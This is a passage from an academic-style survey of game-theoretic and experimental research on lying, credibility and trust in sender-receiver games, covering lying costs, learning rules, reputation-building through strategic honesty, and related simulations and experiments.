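Receivers might instead believe messages because many senders are reluctant to lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, every receiver is rational and the scale has an upper limit. Senders want to seem better than they are, but they lose utility by lying, and the loss rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

In the equilibria Kartik concentrates on, almost everyone exaggerates. Senders with low true values send distinct messages that reveal those values exactly, while those with high values cluster at the top of the scale. Receivers discount for the exaggeration and are right on average. Honesty would not help a sender, because a receiver who expects exaggeration would infer a value lower than the true one. Senders thus bear the burden of lying without misleading anyone on average. They stay close to the truth when that burden is heavy,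 but when it is very light, most of them cluster at the top and the messages convey little.

Kartik doesn't rule out other equilibria, but only these pass a standard test that screens out implausible beliefs. A bigger problem for explaining why lies work is that nobody in the model is systematically fooled. Reluctance to lie can explain why Wang, Spezio and Camerer's senders were more honest than standard theory predicts, but not why their receivers trusted them even more than that honesty warranted. Some receivers probably took messages too literally or reasoned only a step or two about the senders' strategy.

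In the running game, a lying cost that everyone shares makes the receiver believe more messages without making the messages more truthful. With c at 1 and no fine, the threshold is 0.55, so the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth only when the receiver follows 55% of messages. The receiver is still indifferent only when half of the messages are lies, so the share of lies stays the same.

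Differences between senders explain much more about why receivers believe lies. Suppose 60% of senders never lie, and the receiver can't tell which ones they are. If she follows every message, she gets the better option at least 60% of the time, so following is her best choice. The other senders can then put q at 1, lie every time and earn 10. They deceive her in 40% of games even though she is choosing as well as she can.

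Perhaps the most ordinary reason lies work is that a receiver may know what the sender stands to gain without knowing how much the sender minds lying. In the benchmark, she knew everything about the sender's motives. Gneezy's and Sutter's figures suggest that trust is often reasonable under this uncertainty. In the first two of the three treatments, most senders told the truth, so receivers did better by following messages than by going against them. In the third, more than half lied, and receivers did slightly worse by following. A receiver who has dealt with the same sender before can also use that sender's record.

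### The cost of lying and the cost of deceiving

Reluctance to say false things is not quite the same as reluctance to leave people with false beliefs. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models both together and assumes that the available language is imperfect. A job applicant, for example, knows how able she is, but her grades may overstate or understate her ability. The literally truthful report is the one that matches her grades. She incurs a lying cost for departing from it and a deception cost for leaving the employer with the wrong estimate of her ability. She also wants that estimate to be high.

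The two costs have opposite effects. A higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes the report less informative, because the applicant's report then reflects the errors in her grades. A higher deception cost leads her to correct for those errors. The employer then gives the report more weight, which makes exaggeration more tempting, so the average exaggeration grows. The employer expects this exaggeration and subtracts it, so it misleads nobody.

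The figures below come from putting illustrative values into Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas. The applicant knows her ability exactly, and errors in grades have the same variance as ability. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of ability.

| Lying cost | Deception cost | Average exaggeration | Employer's uncertainty that remains (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
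| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% |

The last row shows that as the lying cost shrinks towards zero, reports become almost perfectly informative but wildly exaggerated, and the applicant's own costs grow without limit. Yet at exactly zero, reports no longer depend on the facts and become worthless. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally, and add that a sender in that position would probably refuse to communicate.

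The running game behaves similarly when the lying cost is zero. Guilt about the receiver's loss serves as the deception cost, and unless it outweighs the stake, the threshold stays at 1/2 and the receiver has no reason to listen. So a sender who cares somewhat about the receiver still isn't credible if they give no weight to the literal meaning of the message.

Bertomeu and Cheynel consider only equilibria in which reports and beliefs are linear. Even with no lying cost, other equilibria can convey some information, with the sender revealing only a broad range that contains the truth. It is an open question whether some combination of the two would do better than a linear equilibrium. Their receivers are rational, as in Kartik's model, so their model describes how much people learn from inflated language but can't explain why anyone is deceived by it.

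### Populations that copy instead of reasoning

Everyone in these models reasons at least a little, an assumption that Vieira and Fontanari (2025) drop in *When Less is More*. Senders see a coin toss and either lie or tell the truth about it, and receivers either believe or disbelieve them, with payoffs directly opposed as in the running game. Instead of estimating q, players sometimes compare themselves with someone in the same role and copy that person's strategy if it earned more.

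In a very large population, let x be the share of liars and y the share of believers. Leaving out a factor that sets the overall speed, the shares change at the rates

dx/dt = S x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −R y(1 − y)(2x − 1),

where S and R are what senders and receivers have at stake, meaning the gap between winning and losing a round. Liars multiply while believers are in the majority, and believers decline while liars are in the majority. The balance point is one half of each, which matches the benchmark for rational players, but the population circles it without ever settling there. If the stakes are equal and both shares start at 60%, each swings between 36% and 64% for ever. Lies succeed for part of every cycle because the receivers are still copying people who did well when most senders were honest.

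In Capraro and colleagues' simulations of a die game, by contrast, most players end up lying and most end up disbelieving when lies help the sender and hurt the receiver. Each player takes both roles and copies someone else's habits in both at once. In the mixed equilibrium, five in six senders lie and the same share of receivers disbelieve, whatever the size of the payoffs. The rates in the simulations do depend on the payoffs, so copying doesn't reliably lead a population to the equilibrium.

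Chance eventually breaks the cycles in Vieira and Fontanari's smaller populations. One strategy dies out among the senders and one among the receivers, and from then on the same side wins every round. In large but finite populations, the side with less at stake nearly always wins. Players with more at stake copy successful strategies faster, so their side is the first to become uniform, and the slower side then adapts to it. If the receiver loses 20 from a lie and the sender gains 10, receivers tend to become all believers or all disbelievers first, and senders then learn to exploit them.

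This result depends on the rule that players only copy each other's strategies. A strategy that has died out can't return, even when it would be very profitable. In a population where everyone tells the truth and everyone believes it, a single liar would win every round, but none can appear because there is no liar to copy.

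## How a sender learns how credulous a partner is

Vieira and Fontanari's players only copy one another, whereas a sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can learn from her responses. In the running game, the sender sees after each round whether she followed the message or went against it, and can revise q before the next message. The sender learns as much from her response to a true message as from her response to a lie, because she can't tell them apart when she chooses.

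### Counting and error correction

How the sender should revise q depends on whether the receiver's credulity is fixed or drifts over time. If it is fixed, the standard method is Bayesian counting. The sender starts with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate of following messages is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The sender adds 1 to α each time the receiver follows a message and 1 to β each time she goes against one. The estimate q is the mean of the curve:

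q = α/(α + β).

Starting from Beta(1,1) treats every rate as equally plausible and puts q at 0.5.

The other method, error correction, stores only q itself and moves it part of the way towards the latest result:

new q = q + a(outcome − q).

The outcome is 1 if the receiver followed the message and 0 if she went against it. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far q moves. The example below applies both rules, with a at 0.2, to a receiver who follows three messages and then goes against one.

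| Round | What the receiver does | q by counting | q by error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Follows | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 2 | Follows | 0.750 | 0.680 |
| 3 | Follows | 0.800 | 0.744 |
| 4 | Goes against | 0.667 | 0.595 |

If a quarter of lies are fined 8 and senders feel no guilt, a sender will lie when their estimate of the receiver's credulity is above 0.60. After round 4, the sender who counts will lie and the sender who corrects errors will tell the truth, although both have seen the same receiver make the same choices. If the receiver had rejected the first message and followed the next three, counting would still give an estimate of 0.667, but error correction would give 0.693, so both senders would lie.

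Counting is a kind of error correction with a shrinking learning rate. From Beta(1,1), the first result moves q by a third of the error, the second by a quarter, the third by a fifth and so on. This works well if the receiver never changes, but it makes an experienced sender slow to notice a change. If a receiver follows 100 messages and then starts going against every one, a sender who counts needs 67 rejections before q drops below 0.60, while a sender with a fixed learning rate of 0.2 needs three.

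The fixed rate also has a drawback, because q never settles. If the receiver follows 70% of messages at random, the error-correcting estimate is typically off by about 0.15, however long the game lasts. It will often dip below 0.60, and the sender will stop lying even though the receiver is as credulous as before. An estimate based on counting is off by only about 0.05 after 100 rounds.

Counting also records how much evidence q is based on. A sender with Beta(4,2) and a sender with Beta(40,20) both have a mean of 0.667, so both lie. One more rejection lowers the first sender's mean to 0.571 and the second's to 0.656, so only the first stops lying.

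### Learning that lies pay

Under reward learning, a sender would ignore q, keep separate running averages of the payoffs from lying and from telling the truth, and choose whichever option has the higher average. In the basic running game, this leads to much the same choices as belief learning, because a lie that the receiver follows raises both q and the average for lying.

Belief learning and reward learning differ when the sender has learned about the receiver without lying. Suppose Mr. Johnson, a car dealer, has honestly sold ten sound cars to buyers who all believed him. By counting, his q is now 0.917. When a car with a failing oil pump comes in, a belief learner can see that a lie would probably work, whereas a reward learner knows only that honesty sells cars.

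Belief learners and reward learners also differ when the payoffs change. Suppose a sender in the running game has q at 0.7 and has been earning 5 on average from lying and 3 from the truth. The authorities announce that the fine will rise from 8 to 20, which lifts the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75. A belief learner stops lying at once because q is now below the threshold, while a reward learner keeps lying until enough of the new fines have lowered its average payoff from lying.

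Some of the best evidence on which kind of learning people use comes from a competitive game without messages. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 64 people play the game in pairs, 100 rounds at a time. Each player chose between two actions and saw both choices and the full payoff table after every round. The researchers then fitted three learning rules to the choices, the first of which was reward learning. The second, fictitious play, uses the opponent's past choices to predict the next one and picks the best reply, much like a sender who counts. The third, the influence model, also allows for the opponent's reaction to the player's own past choices.

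The influence model was the best fit for most players, and pure reward learning was the best fit for fewer than 10%. Rewards still influenced their choices. One player in each pair had a tempting action that offered their highest payoff but that they would use least often in equilibrium. Both players would have earned the same in equilibrium, but only 15% of the tempted players outscored their opponents. Tempted players whose choices looked more like belief learning lost by less, though they didn't earn more in total.

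This game made it unusually easy to learn an opponent's beliefs, because the screen showed players everything they needed. A seller whose customer walks out may not know whether she disbelieved him or just disliked the colour. The game also involved no lying, so players had no guilt about lying. The result therefore shows that most people can learn about an opponent from repeated play, but not how often liars do.

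### Exploiting a pattern without reading a mind

A sender can learn how a receiver behaves without thinking about her beliefs. For example, a poker player may notice that raising makes opponents fold without considering what they think the raise means. Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, where they tried to separate this kind of learning from perspective-taking. Many psychologists think that autistic people find perspective-taking difficult and make up for it by learning regularities.

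In the experiment, 53 adults, 27 of them autistic, played a treasure hunt on a small grid against a computer. Only the participant could see the treasure, and the computer always moved in the same general direction as the participant. In 14 of the 21 rounds, the best first move was away from the treasure, which lured the computer onto a tile that trapped it. The participant's moves thus served as messages, and the computer was completely credulous.

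The two groups deceived about equally often when deception was the only way to win, but autistic participants deceived more when it merely raised the score. They deceived less than the comparison group in the first third of the game, but by the last third there was no significant difference. Van Tiel and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants relied on regularities they had learned during play. They found a second sign of this when they reversed the roles, so that the computer tried to trap the participant. Autistic participants took longer over moves that avoided the trap than over moves that didn't, while the comparison group showed no such difference.

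The evidence for two separate methods is weak. When participants were deceiving, both groups slowed down by a similar amount, which is hard to explain if only one group was reasoning effortfully. Everyone had also practised against the computer, which moved mechanically, so anyone could have exploited the pattern. Under the error-correction rule, the autistic participants may have started with a lower q, learned at a higher rate, or both.

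A better test would change what the opponent knows. If the computer could suddenly see the treasure, someone taking its perspective would stop bluffing immediately, while someone relying on the pattern would stop only after a few failed bluffs.

### Lam's model of an adaptive liar

*Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments* (Lam, 2004) presents a full decision procedure for software agents that sometimes compete and sometimes cooperate. In one example, agents pay to pursue goals, and if several pursue the same goal, the one with priority receives its full value. Agent 3 wants a goal worth 20, but agent 2 has priority there. So agent 3 considers telling agent 2 about a nonexistent goal, supposedly worth 24 and costing only 4 to reach.

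Agent 3 first consults its impression of agent 2, a number from −1 to 1:

impression = f(gains, losses, p, n).

Here n is the number of lies agent 3 has told agent 2, and p is the number that worked. Gains are the total won from successful lies, and losses are the total lost from failed ones. The impression is 0 if there have been no lies. It rises with p and with the gains, and falls with the losses. It can be positive only if at least half the lies worked and the gains are at least as large as the losses.

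Agent 3 also asks other agents for their impressions of agent 2 and averages them, giving less weight to agents it doesn't trust. This average is agent 2's reputation. Finally, agent 3 has a risk attitude between 0 (most cautious) and 1 (most adventurous). The decision then takes two steps:

deceivability = g(impression, reputation, risk attitude)

temptation = h(risk attitude, deceivability, gain from the lie).

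Deceivability rises with impression, reputation and risk attitude. Lam's simplest version weights impression and reputation equally and makes the result proportional to risk attitude. Temptation rises with deceivability and risk attitude. In Lam's example of a temptation function, cautious senders give more weight to deceivability and adventurous ones to the gain. The sender lies only if the temptation exceeds its sincerity towards that receiver, a threshold between −1 and 1. If several lies exceed the threshold, it tells the most tempting one. Receivers follow a corresponding procedure, judging how trustworthy the sender is and comparing a message's persuasiveness with their own stubbornness.

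In the adaptive version, the sender's character changes as well. After a round in which no receiver believes it, the sender lowers its risk attitude and raises its sincerity by some percentage. If it has won receivers' trust for more than ten rounds, or has sent nothing for more than ten, it becomes more adventurous and less sincere. The size of these changes depends on recent losses and gains, and heavy losses make the sender retreat faster. Lam averages the losses by the rule

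average loss = w × (previous average) + (1 − w) × (latest loss),

which is error correction with a learning rate of 1 − w.

Lam tested the model in simulated games of 5,000 rounds each and averaged the results across 1,000 games. One rival sender used a counting method by Mui and colleagues and lied to any receiver that had often fallen for lies. The table shows some of the average earnings. A sender whom receivers always believed would have earned 1,868.

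| Sender's rule | Against a mix of receivers | Against adaptive receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lam's model, adaptive | 1,485 | 1,620 |
| Lam's model, fixed character | 923 | 768 |
| Always tell the truth | 726 | 1,068 |
| Lie to receivers with a record of falling for it | 482 | 397 |
| Always lie | −1,903 | −2,387 |

Adaptive senders also did about equally well whatever risk attitude and sincerity they started with, while a fixed sender's earnings depended heavily on both. Against adaptive receivers, the fixed version of Lam's model did worse than plain honesty. Adaptive senders did well against these receivers partly because they learned to be honest with those who quickly stopped believing liars.

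However, these figures make honesty look better than it would in the running game. Lam's simulated senders gain whenever a receiver believes them, whether or not the message is true, but in the running game a believed truth earns nothing. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a sender that estimates q and calculates the expected payoff of lying. Lam discusses an earlier proposal by Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee that compares expected payoffs in this way, but did not simulate it.

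Lam's main objection to counting is that it ignores how much is at stake. If a partner brings you 10 in each of nine rounds and costs you 100 in the tenth, the partner is 90% reliable by count, yet you have lost money overall. This is a good objection to acting on the 90% alone, but it gives no reason to stop counting, because anyone who uses the 90% to calculate an expected payoff gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and refuses to deal with the partner.

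Lam mixes belief learning with reward learning by including the money in the impression. Deceivability also depends on the sender's own risk attitude, so two senders with identical evidence can reach different estimates of the same receiver. A single failure lowers the estimate and makes the sender both more cautious and more sincere. In the threshold rule, q falls and something like c rises, and an observer couldn't tell which change had stopped the lying. Successful honesty adds nothing to the impression. Mr. Johnson's impression of his ten trusting buyers would stay at zero, because he never lied to them.

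Other parts of the model look ad hoc. Lam requires a cautious sender to find a lie less tempting as the gain from it rises, even if the receiver is just as deceivable. This is odd, since caution would normally be a reason to worry about larger losses. The ten-round waiting period has no particular justification, and percentage changes are an awkward way to adjust a sincerity value that can be zero or negative.

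The rules for impressions also contradict each other. Suppose nine lies out of ten succeeded, for a total gain of 90. The impression must be positive if the failed lie lost exactly 90, but negative if it lost even slightly more. Yet Lam also requires the impression to change without jumps.

The agents still work in simulation, and Lam and Leung (2006) later published a journal article on the model, *A Trust/Honesty Model with Adaptive Strategy for Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments*. But the model's success in simulation is weak evidence about how people decide to lie.

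### Human senders over many rounds

Zhang, Moisan and colleagues (2022), in *Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*, had people repeatedly play a game in which a sender can lie to a receiver. The receiver chooses between two cards. The safe card pays the sender 30 and the receiver 20. The risky card pays the receiver either 36 or 4, and only the sender knows which. The sender tells the receiver which it is, truthfully or not. Since the risky card never pays the sender more than 20, the sender always wants the receiver to take the safe one. How much the sender loses when the receiver takes the risky card depends on the condition.

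| | Risky card pays the receiver 36 | Risky card pays the receiver 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's loss in the "Cheap Truth" condition | 10 | 30 |
| Sender's loss in the "Costly Truth" condition | 30 | 10 |

With a trusting receiver, the sender has a reason to lie only when the risky card pays 36. If the lie works, the receiver takes the safe card and never finds out. She can expose the lie only by taking the risky card, so a sender whose lie is exposed also learns that the receiver didn't follow the message.

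In the first experiment, 95 pairs of people played 60 rounds online. Senders seem to have started with some idea of q. In the Costly Truth condition, 15 of 24 lied in the first round when the risky card paid 36, compared with 5 of 25 when it paid 4. Senders lied at about the same rate throughout the game, and they lied no less after the receiver had exposed a lie than after she had missed one.

Zhang and colleagues had expected exposure to make senders more honest, and they took this result to mean that players didn't adapt. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it used only the 16 pairs in which the receiver had exposed at least 15 lies. Anyone who stopped lying after three or four exposures would have been excluded, so the selection favoured senders who don't adapt.

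The second experiment gives a clearer answer because it fixed the receiver's credulity. Each of 108 senders played 60 rounds with each of three computer programs. When a message favoured the risky card, the programs took that card 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Senders knew that the three programs differed but not how. The best plan against the contrary program, which followed only 20% of these messages, is to always recommend the risky card, since the program will then usually take the safe one. This means lying when the risky card pays 4, which helps both sides.

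Senders in the Cheap Truth condition evidently learned how each program responded to them. In their first 15 rounds with the contrary program, they lied about equally often whatever the risky card paid. After that, they lied more when it paid 4. With the program that followed 80% of messages, they lied more when it paid 36. If they had learned only that lying was profitable, they would have lied more at both payoffs.

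In the Costly Truth condition, senders lied most to the program that usually followed them, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change over the rounds. Nor did these senders clearly work out how to handle the contrary program. This may be because the helpful lie protects only 10 points in this condition, compared with 30 in the Cheap Truth condition, which may not have been worth the effort or discomfort of lying. People who were more generous to strangers in a separate task lied less in this condition, as in the first experiment, which suggests that c mattered as well as q.

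Learning about these programs was relatively easy because nothing the sender did could change them. A human receiver who exposes a lie may trust the next message less, so the sender's own choices can change q. A sender who realises this can build trust by telling the truth and exploit it later, as in the model in *How to Lie If You Must* (2025).

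## Telling the truth first in order to be believed later

During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. They kept it transmitting and at first sent accurate and important information, probably to keep Moscow's trust until a false report would do the most damage. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) compares this with a waiter named Vincent in a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When the first guest at a large table ordered a starter, Vincent would say it wasn't the best choice that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The table then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine.

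Both are cases of strategic honesty, and both required a sacrifice during the honest phase. The Germans revealed real secrets, and Vincent gave up a little of the bill. In the running game, each time the sender tells the truth and is believed, the sender gives up the 10 that a lie would have earned.

### When a reputation is worth spending

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) presents the classic model of this choice. A receiver deals repeatedly with a sender without knowing whether the sender is a friend, whose interests match hers, or an enemy, whose interests oppose hers. After each round she finds out whether the message was true, and some rounds matter more than others. Friends tell the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy and ends her trust. An enemy therefore does well to imitate a friend while little is at stake, and to lie once the stakes justify losing that trust.

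Suppose the running game lasts five rounds, with a stake of 10 in each of the first four and K in the last. The receiver follows every message until she catches a lie, and tosses a coin from then on. A sender who lies at once earns 10, then an average of 5 in each of the next three rounds and K/2 in the last, for a total of 25 + K/2. A sender who waits for the last round to lie earns K. Waiting is better only if K is above 50, which is more than five times the stake in each earlier round. If the receiver were doubtful at first, the sender would give up less by waiting, because he earns 10 whenever she disbelieves a truth.

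How much four truths should reassure her depends on what she thinks an enemy would have done. Let a be the probability, at the start, that the sender is honest, and let t be the probability that an enemy would have told only the truth so far. After an unbroken run of truths, the probability that the sender is honest is

a/(a + (1 − a)t).

The table starts from a = 0.2.

| What the receiver thinks enemies do | t after four truths | Probability that the sender is honest | Probability that the fifth message is a lie |
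|---|---|---|---|
| Lie half the time in every round | 0.0625 | 80% | 10% |
| Vary the timing of their first lie, as in equilibrium | 0.137 | 65% | 35% |
| Tell the truth until the fifth round, then lie | 1 | 20% | 80% |

If the receiver expects enemies to wait before lying, four true messages are no evidence that the sender is a friend, since a friend and an enemy would both have sent them. But if she expects enemies to lie at random, the same four messages make her trust the sender at the point when an enemy who has been waiting would lie.

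The equilibrium figures come from the game in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, in which the fifth round counts five times as much as any other. Waiting until that round to lie would be very profitable if no other enemy did it, because receivers would trust anyone with a clean record, but not if every enemy did it, because receivers would expect the lie. In equilibrium, about 14% of enemies wait and the rest lie earlier.

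### A twenty-period experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel ran their experiment in Paris between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly students. In each of 20 periods, the sender learned whether the state was 0 or 1 and reported it, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and afterwards saw the true state. Her loss was the square of the distance between her number and the true state, and a human sender gained whatever she lost. Her best choice in any one period was therefore her own estimate of the probability that the state was 1, so the distance between the message and her choice shows how likely she thought a lie was.

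In the standard sessions, two of the ten senders were computers that always told the truth, and receivers knew this. The software made each human sender lie in 9, 10 or 11 of the 20 periods. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time, but not what those senders stood to gain. Everyone played the whole game five times, and the software matched partners at random each time.

Human senders told four truths and then lied in the fifth period in 28% of games, twice the equilibrium rate. Over the first five periods, these senders earned an average of 361 points, compared with 292 for those who had lied earlier. A receiver who had seen four truths was slightly more likely to be facing one of these senders than a computer, so the chance of a lie was about half, but receivers' choices implied that they put it at about 29%. In the other periods, receivers who hadn't yet caught a lie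 tended to be too suspicious. Those who had caught one chose numbers that, on average, implied a roughly even chance of a lie.

Other sessions changed one or more features of the game. Among receivers who had seen four truths, the last column of the table shows the share whose trust never fell over the first four periods but who became more cautious in the fifth.

| Sessions | Senders who told four truths, then lied | Equilibrium prediction | Receivers who became cautious in period 5 |
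|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Receivers know what senders earn | 19% | 14% | 25% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 14% | 18% |

### Coarse reasoning or equilibrium

Equilibrium predictions fit these results poorly. Senders in the standard sessions waited more often than equilibrium predicts, and they earned more by waiting than by lying early, whereas in equilibrium every tactic in use should earn the same. Senders should also have waited more often when period 5 counted for more, but they waited less often.

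Ettinger and Jehiel propose instead that about three quarters of players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time overall and assumes the same rate in every period, so four truths raise her trust from 20% to 80%. A coarse sender doesn't see that a message affects later trust, and lies at random. Among the remaining quarter, who are rational, senders always wait until period 5 to lie, and receivers become cautious then.

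A sender who lies at random has a 1 in 32 chance of telling four truths and then lying. Since 28% of senders did this, about a quarter of all senders must be rational. The proportion was similar among receivers, 24% of whom became cautious in period 5, while 57% trusted the sender at least as much in each period as in the one before. The cautious receivers earned about 79 points more over the first five periods, close to the 80 that the theory predicts.

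That agreement is the best evidence for the theory, because the calculation did not force the receivers to match the senders. The theory predicts the earnings from deception less accurately. Its formulas imply that waiting should have earned senders about 136 points more than lying early, roughly twice the actual difference of 69. When period 5 counted ten times as much, 19% of senders waited, which is closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the 27% that coarse reasoning predicts.

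The design may also have encouraged coarse reasoning. Receivers knew how often human senders lied but not when. The quota required senders to tell about ten truths, so they may have felt they lost nothing by telling some early. In the sessions that ended after period 5, there was no quota, and only 5% of senders waited, close to the 3% expected if everyone lied at random. Ettinger and Jehiel accept that their theory doesn't explain these sessions, and suggest that people reason differently in a simpler game. But these sessions lacked both the quota and the last 15 periods, and either change could explain the result.

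Receivers learned mainly by being fooled. In the last two games of the standard sessions, 30% of receivers who had met the tactic before became cautious in period 5, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. In sessions where receivers knew what senders earned, the figures were 60% and 17%. In those sessions, the tactic earned senders 375 points in the first game and 386 in the second, compared with 298 and 257 for other tactics, but the difference was not significant from the third game on.

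This kind of deception therefore works best on newcomers. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that it still matters in practice because new people keep replacing experienced ones. A sender with a clean record should also estimate q from how other senders have treated the receiver, because a clean record reassures some receivers and alarms others.

### Lying without losing everything

In Sobel's model and in this experiment, a single lie proves that the sender is not honest, because honest senders never lie. *How to Lie If You Must* also describes trust as easily undermined by attempts at deception. A receiver who only counted truths and lies would be more forgiving. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, that receiver would put the chance that the next message is true at 0.85 after ten truths and one lie.

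Reputations can also survive a lie when receivers reason carefully, provided that even the most honest sender sometimes lies. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) models a very patient sender who meets an endless series of receivers, one at a time. Each receiver sees all earlier messages and whether they were true.

Imagine that the sender is a car dealer like Mr. Johnson. A share p of his cars is sound, with p below one half, and buyers want only sound ones. Each sale is worth 1 to him, and each lie costs him c, which is less than 1 and which only he knows. If buyers knew c, he could not average more than p per car in the long run, which is what he would earn by always telling the truth. When they don't know it, he can average up to

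p[1 + (C − c)/(2p + C(1 − 2p))],

where C is the highest lying cost that buyers think a dealer might have. Suppose that 30% of cars are sound and that lying costs this dealer nothing. If buyers know this, he can earn at most 0.30 per car. If they think that a dealer's lying cost could be as high as 0.5, he can earn up to 0.49, and if it could be 0.9, up to 0.58.

As C approaches 1, the limit approaches 0.60, which is what the dealer could earn if he could publicly commit to a fixed rate of lying. He would then praise every sound car and 43% of the bad ones, so half the cars he praised would be sound, just enough for buyers to be willing to buy. A dealer whose lying cost really is C gains nothing from the buyers' uncertainty, because there is no dealer more honest than he is to imitate.

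In the equilibrium Pei constructs, dealers of every type sometimes lie while buyers are still learning, but the type most reluctant to lie does so least often. A lie therefore lowers a dealer's reputation without destroying it, and he can restore it by telling the truth for a while. The other types lie about every bad car only when buyers are almost sure the dealer is the most reluctant type. Buyers eventually stop learning about the dealer, and his earlier choices affect when they stop and how much he earns afterwards.

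Dishonest dealers can be worse off if buyers think that some dealers are extremely averse to lying. Suppose some moderately honest dealers dislike lying slightly more than they value a sale. If buyers also believe in a much more scrupulous type, the moderately honest dealers can do better by imitating that type. This limits how often they can lie in equilibrium, and a dishonest dealer needs their occasional lies in order to lie without revealing that he is dishonest.

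All of Pei's figures are upper limits, which a patient sender can approach in the most favourable of many possible equilibria. They show that a reputation can survive repeated lies, but not that it usually will.

### Receivers who go by past frequencies

The buyers in that model work out what each type of dealer would do. A simpler receiver uses fictitious play and expects a sender to keep lying as often as before. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study how a player can exploit opponents like this. They compare the player to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. Their games involve actions in general instead of messages, but telling the truth and lying can count as actions.

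They define the deception bonus as the extra payoff from the best possible sequence of actions, compared with announcing fixed probabilities for each action and keeping to them. In the running game, the best announcement is to lie half the time, which earns 5 per round. Suppose the receiver follows a message if the sender has told at least as many truths as lies, and otherwise goes against it. The sender lies first, and she follows. Lies now outnumber truths, so the sender tells the truth, and she goes against it. The record is balanced again, so the sender can repeat the cycle and earn 10 in every round, a bonus of 5. If she tossed a coin whenever the record was balanced, the sender would still average 7.5.

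The sender succeeds here because the receiver is predictable, and gives up nothing to win her trust. Another of Ahmadi and colleagues' games requires a sacrifice. The player can earn 1 in every round, or alternate between earning 0 and earning a much larger amount. Taking the action that earns 0 leads the opponent to expect it again, and to choose the response that makes the player's other action so profitable. In a more extreme game with only five actions, the player needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before earning anything.

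There is no bonus if one action is always best for the opponent, because the player's record then makes no difference. Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in 500 randomly generated games for each setting. On average, it was much larger when one side's gain was the other's loss than when the two sides' payoffs were unrelated. This makes sense, because games with unrelated payoffs often contain outcomes that suit both players, which a player can reach without deception.

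Finding the best sequence can be very difficult. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large game. This offers little protection to the receiver in the running game, because when the sender has only two actions, a computer can find the best sequence exactly, in time that grows with the square of the number of rounds.

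Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, show that keeping a longer record can expose a receiver to more lies. Suppose the dealer with 30% sound cars chooses a fixed rate of lying about the bad ones. Buyers don't know the rate, but each sees a random sample of past sales and buys if at least half of the praised cars in it were sound. If the sample is extremely large, he can lie about almost 43% of bad cars. With a smaller sample, a dealer who lied that often would fail this test about half the time by chance, so he lies less.

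Sood and Best's formula implies that this dealer would lie about roughly 28% of bad cars if buyers saw 100 past sales. If they saw only one or two, his rate of lying wouldn't affect his chance of seeming credible, so he would lie about every bad car. The best sample for buyers is therefore larger than that but still limited. This result assumes that the dealer always lies at the same rate. If he can change it, he can tell the truth in many sales before an important one, and then even a very large sample would mislead the buyer.

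### How a good reputation weakens the evidence against it

So far receivers have found out for certain whether each message was true. More often they have only hints and have to learn how reliable those hints are. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs*, simulate groups of three agents who talk about how honest each of them is. An agent "blushes" on 10% of its lies and never when it tells the truth. The others see the blush but have to learn what it means.

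Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a speaker is telling the truth and believes that blushes are ten times as common with lies as with truths. When the speaker blushes, the listener should still think the statement has a 47% chance of being true. If the speaker is a liar, the listener wrongly attributes many of these blushes to honest statements. Blushing then seems less informative, so the next blush does less damage to the liar's reputation. In the worst cases, the listener comes to think that blushes are about equally common with truths and lies, and in effect ignores them.

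In groups of three ordinary agents this was rare and usually temporary, even when one of them lied 86% of the time. It became much more common when one agent always lied. Kainz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to complete liars never making unflattering admissions about themselves, which listeners would recognize as honest. Three of the four kinds of complete liar they tested reached a reputation of at least 90% more often when the other agents had to learn what blushing meant than when they already knew. The exception was a liar that concentrated on disparaging its enemies.

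These liars never told the truth first. Their most effective strategy was to flatter the agents that seemed least honest, who then praised the liar to the others. The simulation therefore doesn't test strategic honesty as a way to gain a reputation. It does suggest that a reputation gained by honesty could keep protecting a sender who starts lying, if receivers are still learning which signs to trust.

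Kainz and colleagues also moved one listener that had learned to ignore blushes into a group with two new, ordinary agents. On average over 20 runs, it relearned that blushing was a sign of lying, although these agents lied about half the time. But when it returned to the original group, it came to doubt the liar only slightly sooner than if it had never left.

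## Reasoning about what the partner suspects

A sender who counts past responses can estimate credulity only for messages like those already sent. The sender can instead simulate the receiver by working out what she would infer from each possible message, predicting what she would then do, and deriving q from that prediction. This takes more thought, and it goes wrong if the sender misunderstands how the receiver thinks.

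### Four levels of reasoning in a fruit market

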